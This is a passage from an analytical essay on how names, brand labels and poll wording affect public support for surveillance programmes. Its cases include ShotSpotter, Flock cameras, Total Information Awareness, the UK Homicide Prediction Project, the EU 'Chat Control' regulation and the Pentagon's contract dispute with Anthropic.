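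Barnett considers this description biased and points out that only 45% supported the cameras strongly, while 30% supported them "somewhat". The question does include more concrete claims for the cameras than against them. But it also includes the word "surveillance", which evidently did not prevent majority support. The details about 911 calls and civilian staff promote the cameras, but they also describe safeguards, and a resident could reasonably approve of a camera because of them. They would be misleading only if they were untrue or likely to change.

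Opponents dispute that the safeguards are as strong as they sound. After touring the police department's camera centre, a member of the coalition Community Not Cameras said Axon, which supplies the system, could view footage and change the software without telling the police. A police spokesman confirmed that Axon could push updates, but said new functions should stay off by default. If the coalition had paid for a poll, the questions would probably have mentioned Axon's access and left out the violent suspects.

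Barnett compares the 75% with another poll by the same firm, done for the Chamber of Commerce alone. In both 2025 and 2026, 51% of respondents agreed that laws such as those adding street cameras and restricting where some offenders can go "are making Seattle safer and reducing crime". Barnett calls this wording more neutral and sees the result as a sign that support for cameras is weaker than the 75% suggests.

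However, the statement combines two policies, so a person who liked the cameras but not the restrictions had no good answer. It is also about whether the policies work, and people can support a camera programme before they are convinced it has reduced crime. The 24-point gap is therefore a poor measure of how much the favourable wording added.

The poll's sponsors also chose which uses to ask about. Support was 74% for cameras at event venues, 71% for cameras in areas with open-air drug markets and 68% for live monitoring in high-crime areas. The survey didn't ask about residential neighbourhoods, where people might worry more about their own privacy, according to KIRO 7's *Poll Shows Broad Support for Seattle Surveillance Cameras* (2026).

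FOX 13 then reported that 75% of voters supported "expanding public safety CCTV camera programs", but the poll question was about using cameras after a 911 call. Someone could approve of that use and still not want more cameras. The difference mattered because the mayor had paused the expansion while outside experts reviewed the system. The chamber's chief executive urged officials not to "roll back investments in public safety", a phrase that covers police patrols and much else besides cameras.

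### Gunshot detectors

Polls on gunshot detectors show more clearly how critics and manufacturers write questions. In its January 2022 survey, the campaign group Campaign Zero also asked registered voters whether cities should buy ShotSpotter. The published questionnaire, *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2022), contains four versions of the question, each of which names the company, describes the technology and then adds a different criticism.

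| Criticism in the question | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Support among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company denied recording voices, but courts have admitted its voice recordings as evidence | 47% | 32% | 21% | 59% |
| It costs up to $90,000 per square mile, against about $5,000 for other anti-violence work | 37% | 40% | 22% | 48% |
| Studies found that it does not reduce gun crime | 33% | 39% | 27% | 46% |
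| 90% of alerts find no evidence of a crime | 29% | 47% | 24% | 38% |

About 260 people answered each version. Campaign Zero doesn't say how it divided them, but the nearly equal groups suggest a random split. If so, this part of the poll works like an experiment in which every version uses the same name. Support was 18 points lower in the version about alerts than in the one about voice recordings, and the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points. Comparing the highest and lowest results exaggerates the gap somewhat, but the gap is too large to be chance alone.

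A criticism can also fail to reduce support. The version about voices accused a senior executive of making a false statement, yet it was the only one in which supporters outnumbered opponents. Some voters may have seen recordings that hold up in court as an advantage. Because every version contained a criticism, the poll can't show how many people would have supported ShotSpotter without one.

A poll commissioned by the manufacturer, SoundThinking, had a very different result. The company's *What Chicago Voters Think About Gunshot Detection, and Why We Asked* (2026) reports that the polling firm Change Research surveyed 616 likely Chicago voters in April 2026. After hearing arguments from supporters and opponents, 69% supported the use of "gunshot detection technology" in the city.

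Support in the Chicago poll was 69%, 40 points higher than in Campaign Zero's version about alerts (29%). Differences in the facts the questions gave probably explain part of the gap, since changing only the criticism moved support by 18 points in 2022. Campaign Zero's respondents also heard no arguments in favour, apart from a description of what the system was for. The "not sure" answer, which more than a fifth of them chose, may explain some of the rest. Among those with an opinion, support in the version about voices was 59%, only 10 points below the Chicago result.

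Several other differences could explain the remaining gap. Chicago voters live with more gun violence than most Americans, and the polls were four years apart. Chicago had also stopped using ShotSpotter by 2026, so its residents were judging a system they used to have, while most of Campaign Zero's respondents barely knew it. The Chicago question used a generic term and the 2022 questions used the brand name, but with so many other differences, the effect of the name could be zero or several points in either direction.

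Both sponsors also asked questions that could hardly produce unfavorable results. In SoundThinking's poll, 94% agreed that it was important for the city to be able to detect and respond to gunfire quickly. A resident who opposed the microphones but wanted faster responses to 911 calls would have agreed too. Campaign Zero asked people to rank five "ShotSpotter facts" by how much each concerned them. All five were criticisms, and respondents had no way to say that none of them was worrying.

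Campaign Zero found that 84% favoured independent validation, but its question had a similar problem. The alternative was that "requiring a bunch of independent verification only adds cost and red tape". "A bunch of" makes the requirement sound excessive and "only" implies it has no benefit, so people with moderate doubts about the cost had to choose between two strong statements. Most voters probably do want some validation, but the 84% figure is a poor measure of how many.

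Even a neutral question can be reported inaccurately. YouGov reported that 11% of voters had heard a great deal about ShotSpotter, but those voters had answered a question about how much attention they paid to news about "technology like ShotSpotter". YouGov's article also covered the popular result on validation and left out all four questions about support.

SoundThinking published its poll partly for investors. In its article, the company says investors often ask whether political fights over gunshot detection reflect what residents want, and it presents the answer as evidence of lasting demand. This commercial motive helps to explain why the article emphasises the 69% and the 88% support on the city's Southeast Side. It doesn't make the result wrong, and the company released its full results and methods for others to check. If a tenth of the sample lived on the Southeast Side, the margin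 of error on the 88% would be about 8 points.

### Can a brand name become a hostile label?

A brand name starts as the company's own choice, unlike a counter-name, which critics invent. Flock's full name, Flock Safety, includes a reassuring word that many police programmes also use, but the public has mostly dropped "Safety". Seets notes that people know the company's plate readers better as "Flock cameras", and Navigator's respondents judged them under that name.

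Politicians now campaign against the shorter name. Two bills in the US Congress are titled "Stop Flock Abuse Act" and "Ban Flock Act", although Seets describes them as proposals to regulate or ban plate readers in general. NPR's *Flock cameras draw opposition from across the political spectrum* (2026) reports that candidates from both parties came out against the cameras before the midterm elections. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, said that the police needed public safety tools but denied that favourable label to Flock cameras.

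Defenders of these systems prefer technical names. In August 2026, ten police organisations published the National Sheriffs' Association's *Joint Statement on Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR) Technology* (2026), whose title contains no brand name. SoundThinking's article on Chicago uses "gunshot detection" throughout and never "ShotSpotter", the name Campaign Zero used in its questions. Both choices suggest that defenders see little benefit in the brand names, though they may simply want to discuss the whole technology.

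Some critics combine the brand with a second unfavourable word. In its online *Official Flock Camera Poll*, the Democratic fundraising group Blue Wave America asks supporters whether they want "Flock surveillance cameras" in their city. It then asks whether they worry that the Trump administration could use the cameras against Americans, and finally requests money. The form doesn't measure public opinion, because the group chose whom to invite and what to suggest to them. It may still spread the phrase to many more people than a careful survey would.

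"Flock" has therefore become a hostile label in political campaigns. But the polls don't show that it reduces support more than "license plate reader" does, since NPI and Navigator found nearly equal opposition under the two names. The different samples weaken this comparison, and so does the publicity about Flock. By September 2026, 61% of Navigator's respondents had heard about the use of Flock cameras, so many people who read "license plate reader" in another survey may have thought of Flock anyway. If they did, the bad news about Flock would have reduced support under both names.

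KIRO 7 illustrated its article on the Seattle poll with a photograph captioned "Flock cameras", although the poll was about police CCTV and the city's plate-reading software had come from Axon. When people use one brand's name for a whole technology, that brand's scandals can affect competitors that had no part in them.

A brand name covers only one company, so a council that has promised to get rid of Flock could switch to another supplier and leave the police with the same ability to search drivers' movements. Residents who had objected to the misuse they read about might believe they had won. Switching suppliers would be less likely to satisfy a campaign against "license-plate readers", but that campaign would lack a short name that most voters already know.

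## Programmes renamed after or before public criticism

The US Defense Department renamed a system for searching people's records in 2003, during a public dispute over it, but the system still lost its funding four months later. Britain's Ministry of Justice renamed a project on predicting violent crime, probably before the public had heard of it, but journalists reported the old name when the project became public. Both changes seem to have failed, though a successful one would be much harder to find.

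### Total Information Awareness

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched Total Information Awareness in 2002, in response to the attacks of September 2001. The hijackers had taken flying lessons but shown little interest in take-off or landing, and had bought one-way tickets late and with cash. None of these actions had to be illegal, but together they might have looked suspicious. According to the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), DARPA wanted software that could find patterns like this in records of everyday transactions, such as visa applications, car rentals and purchases of airline tickets and chemicals.

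DARPA's system would have searched a mass of records for a pattern and then identified the people who fitted it, whereas an ordinary investigation starts with a suspect and then looks for records. Most of the databases were privately held, and they might have contained traces of most Americans' daily lives. The word "Total" in the programme's name therefore described its ambition fairly. John Poindexter, who ran the DARPA office in charge, said in August 2002 that its list of transaction types was "meant to be inclusive".

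The office's logo, which showed an eye on top of a pyramid and looking out over the globe, made the project seem more sinister. The office removed the logo from its website around the end of 2002, months before changing the programme's name. Poindexter was also controversial because he had been convicted over the Iran-Contra affair, a secret arms deal of the 1980s, though the conviction was later overturned. Critics had plenty to object to besides the word "Total", above all the search of innocent people's records.

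In early 2003, Congress ordered DARPA to report on the Total Information Awareness programme and barred any deployment without congressional approval. In the report, dated 20 May, DARPA announced the programme's new name, Terrorism Information Awareness. Route Fifty's *TIA swaps 'Terrorism' for 'Total'* reported DARPA's explanation that the old name had given some people the impression of "a system for developing dossiers on U.S. citizens". DARPA said that this had never been the objective, and that the new name would make clear that the targets were foreign terrorists.

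The change replaced a word about the system's reach with one about its purpose and kept the initials. It may have been a sensible choice, since Pew later found that mentioning terrorism increased support for government data collection. But people who had followed the argument already knew the programme was meant to fight terrorism, so they learned nothing from the new name. People who hadn't followed it might have been misled into thinking the system would search only terrorists' records, which was at least as wrong as thinking it would keep a file on every citizen.

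Only the programme's name changed, according to Route Fifty. Its components still included software to reveal links between people, recognise faces and identify people from a distance. It had $9.2 million that year, and the Defense Department was asking for $20 million for the next. This makes it an unusually good case for isolating the effect of a name. However, Congress received the new name in a report that also contained eight pages of references to privacy safeguards, so if legislators had become more supportive that summer, the safeguards could have been the reason.

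In September 2003, Congress banned spending on the programme under either name, on its individual components and on "any successor program". Legislators evidently thought the programme might be renamed again. But the vote is poor evidence that the new name failed to persuade anyone, because another scandal came first. In July, news broke that Poindexter's office was planning an online market where traders could bet on events in the Middle East, possibly including terrorist attacks. Poindexter resigned in August.

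Much of the research moved to a group that builds technology mainly for the National Security Agency, and the key projects were again given new names, apparently to conceal what they were. They kept their funding, often under the same contracts. The National Research Council took this account from a 2006 article in the *National Journal*, which relied on documents and intelligence sources. The projects may have been able to continue because the ban exempted counter-terrorism tools listed in a classified annex, provided that agencies used them only abroad or against people who were not US citizens.

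Researchers lost funding for a "privacy appliance", a device that was meant to sit between government analysts and private databases, block searches that would identify ordinary citizens, and keep a log of searches that nobody could alter. Critics had got rid of this device and both of the programme's public names, but the search technology that had worried them survived. The National Research Council concluded that the ban had driven the Pentagon's data mining out of public view and freed it from earlier legal restrictions. The legal scholar K. A. Taipale thought that the apparent victory for civil liberties would probably prove pyrrhic.

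### The Homicide Prediction Project

In April 2025, Statewatch, a British civil liberties charity, revealed that the Ministry of Justice was studying how to predict who would kill. Statewatch had obtained documents about the "Homicide Prediction Project" through freedom of information requests. According to Statewatch, an agreement between the ministry and Greater Manchester Police covered data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects. The data included "health markers", such as those for mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability, which the ministry expected to be useful for prediction.

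The Ministry of Justice (2023) gave a narrower account in its reply to the first information request, writing that it was acquiring police data only on people who had both a conviction from before 2015 and a full risk assessment by prison or probation staff. The two accounts may be compatible, because someone with an old conviction can later be a victim or a witness.

The number of people is harder to reconcile. The ministry published its final report, *Risk of serious violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, on 16 December. Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025) studied 274,811 people but had local police data on only 8.4% to 8.7% of them, or about 23,000 to 24,000 people, from two police forces. The figure in the agreement with Manchester alone was at least 100,000. Setchi and colleagues explain that the police shared much less than expected, mainly because of strict rules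 on how long they may keep data. The range in the agreement may have been an advance estimate, or the ministry may have received records that it could not match to anyone in its sample.

Statewatch and the ministry also disagreed about whether the project was building a tool. In 2023, the ministry described it as a pilot "for research purposes only" that would not affect any individual's treatment. Statewatch pointed to the internal documents, which mentioned the system's "future operationalisation". The final report partly supports both accounts, since it describes no working tool but recommends changes to the ministry's future risk predictors, such as adding data on violence in prison. Those predictors affect people because probation staff use them when writing court reports and planning supervision.

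The study's recommendations could soon be put to use, because a new system called Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths is due to replace the current risk assessment system during 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026). It isn't clear whether the new system will follow them.

The study's results suggest that the name "homicide prediction" overstated what the models could do. The models estimated the risk of serious non-sexual violence, which includes many offences besides homicide. Of the men whom the chosen model flagged as more likely to commit such an offence, only about one in five did so within nine years, though this was well above the 4.5% rate for all men in the sample. Of the women it flagged, about one in fifteen did so.

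The project's later name, "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment", was also an overstatement. Setchi and colleagues found no evidence that data from local police significantly improved the ministry's predictions, though they had too little of this data to rule out a benefit. Health information was also less useful than the ministry had hoped, with no health variable among the 100 most useful for predictions about men.

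### When did the ministry change the name?

Computing's *Government’s 'murder prediction' tool is based on ‘racist’ data* and The Decoder's *NGO warns against British murder prediction system* both reported that the project was first called the Homicide Prediction Project and later renamed "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment". The public record does not show when or why the ministry changed the name, though the surviving dates narrow down the possibilities.

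| Date | Event | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The prime minister asks whether sharing police data could improve risk assessments | None known |
| January 2023 | The project begins, according to Statewatch | None known |
| 18 May 2023 | Date of the data agreement with Greater Manchester Police | "Homicide predictor modelling", in the title of the file |
| 23 November 2023 | The ministry answers the first information request | "Homicide Prediction Project", in the request |
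| 9 October 2024 | The ministry refuses a second request | "Homicide Prediction Project", in the request |
| April 2025 | Statewatch and the press reveal the project | Press reports give both the old and the new name |
| 16 December 2025 | The ministry publishes the final report | "Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service" |

The ministry had probably changed the name by the time the story broke, because press coverage described the change as already made. It may have done so in the preceding six months, since the Ministry of Justice (2024) mentioned no new name when it refused the second request, and wrote that the project's status had not changed enough to justify a new answer. This evidence is weak because officials may not have considered a new name a change of status, and they often repeat whatever name a requester has used.

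The ministry may have renamed the project to avoid bad publicity. It had known since September 2023 that someone outside the ministry was asking about a "Homicide Prediction Project", and a duller name might have made the eventual story less interesting.

A more innocent explanation is that officials may simply have wanted a name that fitted the work. The new name is very close to the prime minister's original question in 2021, which was whether better data sharing between the police and the probation service could improve risk assessments. "Homicide" was also too narrow. England and Wales have about 600 homicides a year, but Setchi and colleagues estimate that courts there convict people of homicide or similarly violent offences more than 4,600 times a year.

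However, the ministry itself used the old name, "homicide predictor", in its files, and its 2023 letter described most of the project's aims in terms of homicide. If the ministry changed the name for accuracy, the replacement was an odd choice, because it left out the violence, the prediction and the people whose risk the ministry was assessing. The title of the final report shows that the ministry could write a sober and informative name.

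The body of the final report uses neither of the earlier names, so somebody who read about the Homicide Prediction Project in April 2025 could easily have missed its results in December. A published note of the name change would have prevented this. The report mentions *The Guardian*'s April article, but the headline it quotes lacks the phrase "murder prediction", which appears in the version Statewatch quotes. The newspaper may have edited its own headline, so this isn't evidence that the ministry removed the phrase.

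### Renaming in public and in private

Because people already knew the programme's old name, DARPA had to give a reason for the new one, and critics could check whether anything else had changed. Congress could also write both names into the ban. In its announcement, DARPA treated the public's fears partly as a misunderstanding caused by one word, although many critics understood the plan well enough and disliked it.

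Officials who rename a system before the public knows about it don't have to explain the change. The new name may also affect whether people hear of the system. A journalist looking through a list of government projects would probably stop at "Homicide Prediction Project" but might skip "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment". Survey experiments can't measure this effect, because researchers tell every respondent that the system exists. For an organisation that wants to avoid attention, a dull name may even be better than a pleasant one, because a friendly name like "Public safety network" might make residents want to know more.

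The advantage depends on nobody finding the old name. In Euronews, Desmarais (2025) called the British project a "murder prediction" programme and identified it as the Homicide Prediction Project. Computing wrote that the ministry had "rebranded" it. The ministry thus got little benefit from the milder name in the press, which also reported the renaming. Whatever the reason for the change, readers could easily have taken it as a sign that officials had something to hide.

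What remained of DARPA's programme did better after its second change of name, which took place in secret. The Associated Press reported in February 2004 that some of the projects had survived and moved to intelligence agencies, but the *National Journal* did not report where the work had gone, or that the key projects had new names, until 2006. The new names probably helped to conceal the projects' connection to the original programme, but so did the secrecy of intelligence work.

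The FBI also renamed its Carnivore system during a public fight. The system, which became widely known in 2000, picked out a suspect's communications from an internet provider's traffic. The FBI presented it as more selective than an ordinary wiretap, but the name suggested that it devoured whatever it found. In early 2001, the FBI began calling it DCS1000, which means nothing to an outsider, though journalists often added that it was formerly known as Carnivore. The September 11 attacks came months later and changed the debate about surveillance, so nobody can tell how much the new name would have helped otherwise.

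### Why failed names are easier to find

These cases are weak evidence that renaming a monitoring system doesn't work, because they are not a fair sample. Historians and journalists mostly find out about a new name after somebody has exposed the system, so they rarely see the names that succeeded in avoiding attention.

News reports can make renaming seem to fail more often than it does. Suppose public bodies give dull new names to 100 monitoring systems. Ninety never make the news. Reporters discover the other ten, and public anger ends eight of those. Anyone relying on news reports would find ten cases and eight failures, and might conclude that renaming fails 80% of the time, when the true figure would be 8%. The ninety unreported systems would not prove that the new names had worked, though, because most government projects attract little attention under any name.

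The timing of a new name also makes its effect hard to judge. Officials have most reason to rename a programme when criticism is at its worst, but criticism usually declines from that point whatever they do, so the new name may seem to have caused a decline that would have happened anyway. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a programme in enough trouble to need a new name may already be about to lose its funding, as DARPA's perhaps was in May 2003. Its end would then make the new name look useless or even harmful.

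Even a complete history of one programme could not show how renaming it affected public support, because nobody can observe the same programme in the same months under its old name. If Total Information Awareness had kept its name, Congress might have cut off its funding before September 2003, imposed a stricter ban or done the same thing.

Researchers could get better evidence by starting from a list that doesn't depend on the news, such as every project in a department's research budget or every data protection assessment by a ministry. They could then follow the projects for several years and compare those that were renamed with similar ones that kept their names. This would reveal some of the discreet names that news archives miss. It would still not be an experiment, because officials choose which projects to rename, and probably choose the ones that worry them most. Classified projects,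 including those that survived the ban on DARPA's programme, would mostly be missing from the list.

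## Powers that carry two names at once

In two current disputes, the opposing sides use different names for the same power. European Union institutions have spent more than four years negotiating a "Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse", which opponents call "Chat Control". In the United States, the Pentagon asked the AI company Anthropic to let it use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic objected that these could include "mass domestic surveillance".

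### What a detection order would have required

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the regulation in May 2022. Providers of messaging, e-mail and similar services would have had to assess how offenders might use their services to abuse children, and reduce the risk. If a significant risk remained, a court or independent authority could have issued a detection order requiring a particular service to search its users' content for a limited time. The European Commission's *Protection of children against online sexual abuse* (2023) describes detection as a last resort.

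Because the order would have applied to a service rather than a suspect, a messaging app could have been required to check photos from millions of people whom nobody suspected of anything.

A service can find known abuse images by turning each photo into a short code, or digital fingerprint, and comparing it with a list of fingerprints from confirmed material. The proposal also covered new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. No list exists for these, so AI software has to estimate whether a photo or conversation is suspicious, and it makes more mistakes than matching does. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent photo in 10,000, a service that carried 100 million photos a day would produce about 10,000 false alarms each day.

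End-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use, creates another obstacle because only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the provider cannot search its contents. The usual proposed solution is client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone checks the content before encryption or after decryption. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a group of security researchers argued in 2021 that this amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a child protection organisation, argues that the technology for matching known images is effective and preserves privacy.

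### Where the law stands in December 2026

The EU has not adopted the regulation. A temporary law from July 2026 allows but does not require providers to scan messages for abuse material until 3 April 2028. It excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan under these rules, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026).

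The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, disagree about the permanent version. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that the Council wants to drop detection orders and make voluntary scanning permanent. The Parliament wants to keep compulsory orders but aim them at particular suspects and require a judge's approval. Alexandersson (2026) reports in *Chat Control 2* that the Council's negotiators said after talks in September that they had no mandate to accept such orders for private messages.

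The words "voluntary" and "compulsory" are therefore misleading about how many people the software would check. The Council's version would let a company choose to scan every user, without giving users a say, while the Parliament's version would require a company to search, but only people under suspicion. Reuter quotes the president of the German Bar Association, who argues that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become lawful just because it is voluntary for service providers.

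Negotiators have also introduced the term "search plans" for documents in which a company would describe its scanning technology and its protections against errors. Rudl reports that even the German government's negotiators were unsure what the term meant and rejected the plans for that reason.

By June, negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted messages. But a document leaked on 1 December shows that Ireland, which chairs the Council, has proposed removing the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. National ambassadors discussed the law on 2 December, and the next round of talks with the Parliament is due on 8 December.

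### Support of 18% and 87%

Supporters and opponents of message scanning can both cite polls with large majorities. In the summer of 2023, the Commission surveyed 26,270 adults across the EU. In 2021, when the EU was negotiating the first temporary law, Patrick Breyer, then a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, commissioned a poll in ten countries. Breyer says the question was about searches for "presumed suspicious content" in the hunt for child pornography.

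Campaigners have since added their own polls. ECPAT, a network that opposes the sexual exploitation of children, and the NSPCC, a British children's charity, surveyed 25,151 people in Britain and 15 EU countries (ECPAT, 2023). The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, commissioned a Swedish poll in April 2026, which *Chat Control* (Alexandersson, 2026) summarises.

| Source | Where | What the question was about | Result |
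|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2023 | 27 EU countries | Detection in messages, "in case of a significant risk" on a specific platform | 87% support |
| European Commission, 2023 | 27 EU countries | The same, in end-to-end encrypted messages | 83% support |
| ECPAT, 2023 | Britain and 15 EU countries | Detection on end-to-end encrypted platforms | More than 70% support |
| Breyer, 2021 | 10 EU countries | "Automatic searching of all personal electronic mail and messages of each citizen" | 18% support, 72% oppose |
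| CDT, 2026 | Sweden | Access to private messages without a court order | 81% say nobody should have it |

The Commission's result for messages is 69 points above Breyer's. The names cannot explain this gap, because apparently neither question used them. The Commission asked about "this proposed law" and about detecting abuse material, and the wording that Breyer published does not include "Chat Control". Both questions also mentioned finding child abuse material as the purpose. The questions differed most in how many people would be searched. Breyer's included "all" and "each citizen", while the Commission's was limited to a risky platform. The polls also covered different countries and years, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from those words.

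Both descriptions were incomplete. Breyer's overstated the 2021 law, which allowed but did not require companies to scan, so someone whose e-mail provider chose not to scan would have been unaffected. The Commission accurately described its proposal's condition about significant risk, but did not tell respondents that an order could cover everyone on the platform or that the software makes mistakes. It did tell them that the tools could interfere with users' privacy, and 85% still supported using AI to find new abuse images.

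In *Manipulative EU opinion poll no justification for indiscriminate chat control*, Breyer objects that people could not have understood from the Commission's questions that software would search private messages indiscriminately. Two of the questions did mention messages, and one explained end-to-end encryption. But his criticism is fair about "indiscriminately", because nothing in the questions indicated that innocent people's messages would be checked too.

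Respondents to the European Commission's *Flash Eurobarometer 532 (Protection of Children against Online Sexual Abuse)* were first told that existing tools help to rescue victims and bring offenders to justice, and that without a new law, detecting abuse in online exchanges would become illegal. When then asked about the proposed law, 78% supported it and 13% opposed it. The survey used an online quota sample, so its large size does not guarantee that it represented the public well.

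In the report, 96% thought detecting child abuse was at least as important as online privacy. This figure combines the 60% who chose "more important" with the 36% who chose "equally important". An opponent could use the same answers to report that 38% thought privacy was at least as important as detection.

The survey also provides weak support for what governments now want. Before hearing about the proposal, 55% of respondents thought the law should oblige companies to act in some circumstances, while 41% preferred voluntary action. France was an exception, with 64% in favour of voluntary action. The Council has since chosen the voluntary approach, which was less popular overall.

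Alexandersson, who campaigns against the regulation, presents the 81% in the Swedish poll as an indirect "no" to Chat Control. But people can want a court order before anyone reads their messages and still accept software that compares photos with a list. On the poll's question about fighting serious crime, 46% preferred to do so without continuous monitoring of the public's encrypted messages and 36% preferred such monitoring, a 10-point lead with a margin of error between 5 and 6 points. Three years earlier, 85% of Swedes in the Commission's survey had supported detecting abuse material in encrypted messages on risky platforms. Some may have changed their minds, but the later question was about "continuous" monitoring and "serious crime", which probably made people think of different things.

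Supporters' polls have similar weaknesses. In IWF's *Strong public support for EU child sexual abuse legislation*, 88% of more than 6,000 adults in Germany, Italy and Poland wanted their governments to back the law. Few people would want their government to oppose a law against child sexual abuse, so we can learn little from this result about whether they would accept a search of their own messages. ECPAT asked more directly about privacy, and 71% were willing to give up some privacy online to protect children, but "some" could mean anything from an age check to a search of every photo.

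### Who uses the name "Chat Control"?

Opponents were using the name "chat control" 15 months before the Commission published its proposal. In February 2021, the Swedish Pirate Party circulated a briefing against "indiscriminate messaging and chat control" (Piratpartiet, 2021). The briefing mainly targeted the first temporary law but also predicted a compulsory version. Opponents now call the temporary rules "Chat Control 1" and the permanent regulation "Chat Control 2".

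By 2026, the name had spread well beyond campaigners, particularly in German. Rudl writes that most people know the regulation as "Chatkontrolle". When EU governments renewed the temporary law in July, the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“* put the word in quotation marks, while *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, did not.

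Other headlines on the same decision were more descriptive or closer to the official name. Euronews chose *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026), and the Singaporean broadcaster CNA chose *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026). Neither headline states both what is scanned and why. Four days later, Euronews used the counter-name in *What is the EU's 'Chat Control'?* (2026), presumably because people were searching for that term.

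Child protection groups still use the official name. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*, reports that the IWF urged the Irish government to agree on the "Child Sexual Abuse Regulation" without delay. The day before, Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, combined the opponents' name, "Chat Control", with a second hostile term, "Mass Scanning", and publicised a protest letter from nearly 600 scientists.

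German politicians adopted the opponents' name, "chat control", in October 2025, after a public campaign against the proposal. Justice minister Stefanie Hubig said that "anlasslose Chatkontrolle" (chat control without grounds for suspicion) must be taboo in a state governed by law. Jens Spahn, who leads the conservatives in parliament, compared it to opening everybody's letters as a precaution. Germany did not back the proposal, and the Council postponed its vote.

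### Did governments change their position?

By October 2023, the European Parliament had agreed to replace scans of entire services with targeted surveillance under a warrant (Fortune, 2023). The EU Council approved a version in November 2025, a month after Germany's announcement. A critic quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) described that version as free of the explicit duty to scan all private messages.

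These changes followed the spread of the counter-name, but that does not show that the name caused them. Scientists were warning about encryption in the same years, and some politicians expected courts to strike the law down. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in the Parliament, still uses this legal argument. The campaign might have succeeded equally well under another name. The proposal's troubles may also have helped spread the name, since a proposal in trouble attracts more coverage and journalists need a short word for it.

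Later events suggest that the name did not decide the outcome. In March 2026, the Parliament rejected automated checks of unknown material by a single vote, and the temporary law lapsed that spring. By July, governments and the Parliament had revived it. In November, at least nine governments wanted to let companies look for known images, new images and grooming. The German interior ministry now supports voluntary scanning without suspicion, according to a campaign alliance that Reuter quotes, although the government had ruled out "anlasslose Chatkontrolle" (chat control without specific grounds) a year earlier.

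Politicians can reject the name of a power and still accept much of the power itself, as happened in Sweden. Before the 2026 election, the internet provider Bahnhof asked parties whether they would oppose "Chat control, general mass surveillance" and proposals that weaken encryption. Alexandersson's earlier post, also titled *Chat Control* (2026), reports that the Centre Party promised to reject general mass surveillance and weaker encryption, though it had voted in July to extend voluntary scanning by companies. The two positions are consistent if the party doesn't regard such scanning as general mass surveillance. But a voter could easily have taken the answer as a promise to oppose the whole scheme, especially because Bahnhof had combined three things in one question.

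### "All lawful purposes" and "mass surveillance"

The Pentagon and Anthropic are in dispute over the terms of a contract. Anthropic wanted it to rule out using its model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Claude can read and summarise large amounts of text, so an agency could use it to combine records on far more people than its analysts would have time to study. In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company supported lawful foreign intelligence work but would not remove the two limits.

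Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote the same week that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. He asked Anthropic to let the department use Claude for "all lawful purposes". If both men had meant the same thing by "mass surveillance", they would have had little to argue about, because permitting only lawful uses would already have excluded it.

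Amodei thought some mass surveillance was legal. For example, he said the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could assemble these scattered records into a picture of almost anyone's life. In his view, such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with the technology.

US law has no general definition of "mass surveillance" that would settle the argument. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act regulates "electronic surveillance", which it defines mainly by how an agency obtains communications and whose they are. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location history. The ruling did not directly address location data sold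 by commercial brokers, and agencies have bought such data without warrants.

In ordinary speech, "mass surveillance" usually means watching many people without suspecting them individually. An AI system that built profiles of millions of Americans from purchased data would fit this meaning even if every purchase were legal. Parnell's claim is easier to defend if the term covers only large-scale searches that the law forbids, but then the claim is true by definition and the public learns nothing from it about purchased data.

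The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal with another label, designating the company a "supply-chain risk". The term suggests a supplier that might sabotage equipment or work for a hostile country. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

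Both cases concerned the designation, not the legality of any particular surveillance, so the rulings do not establish which side described the contested permission more accurately.

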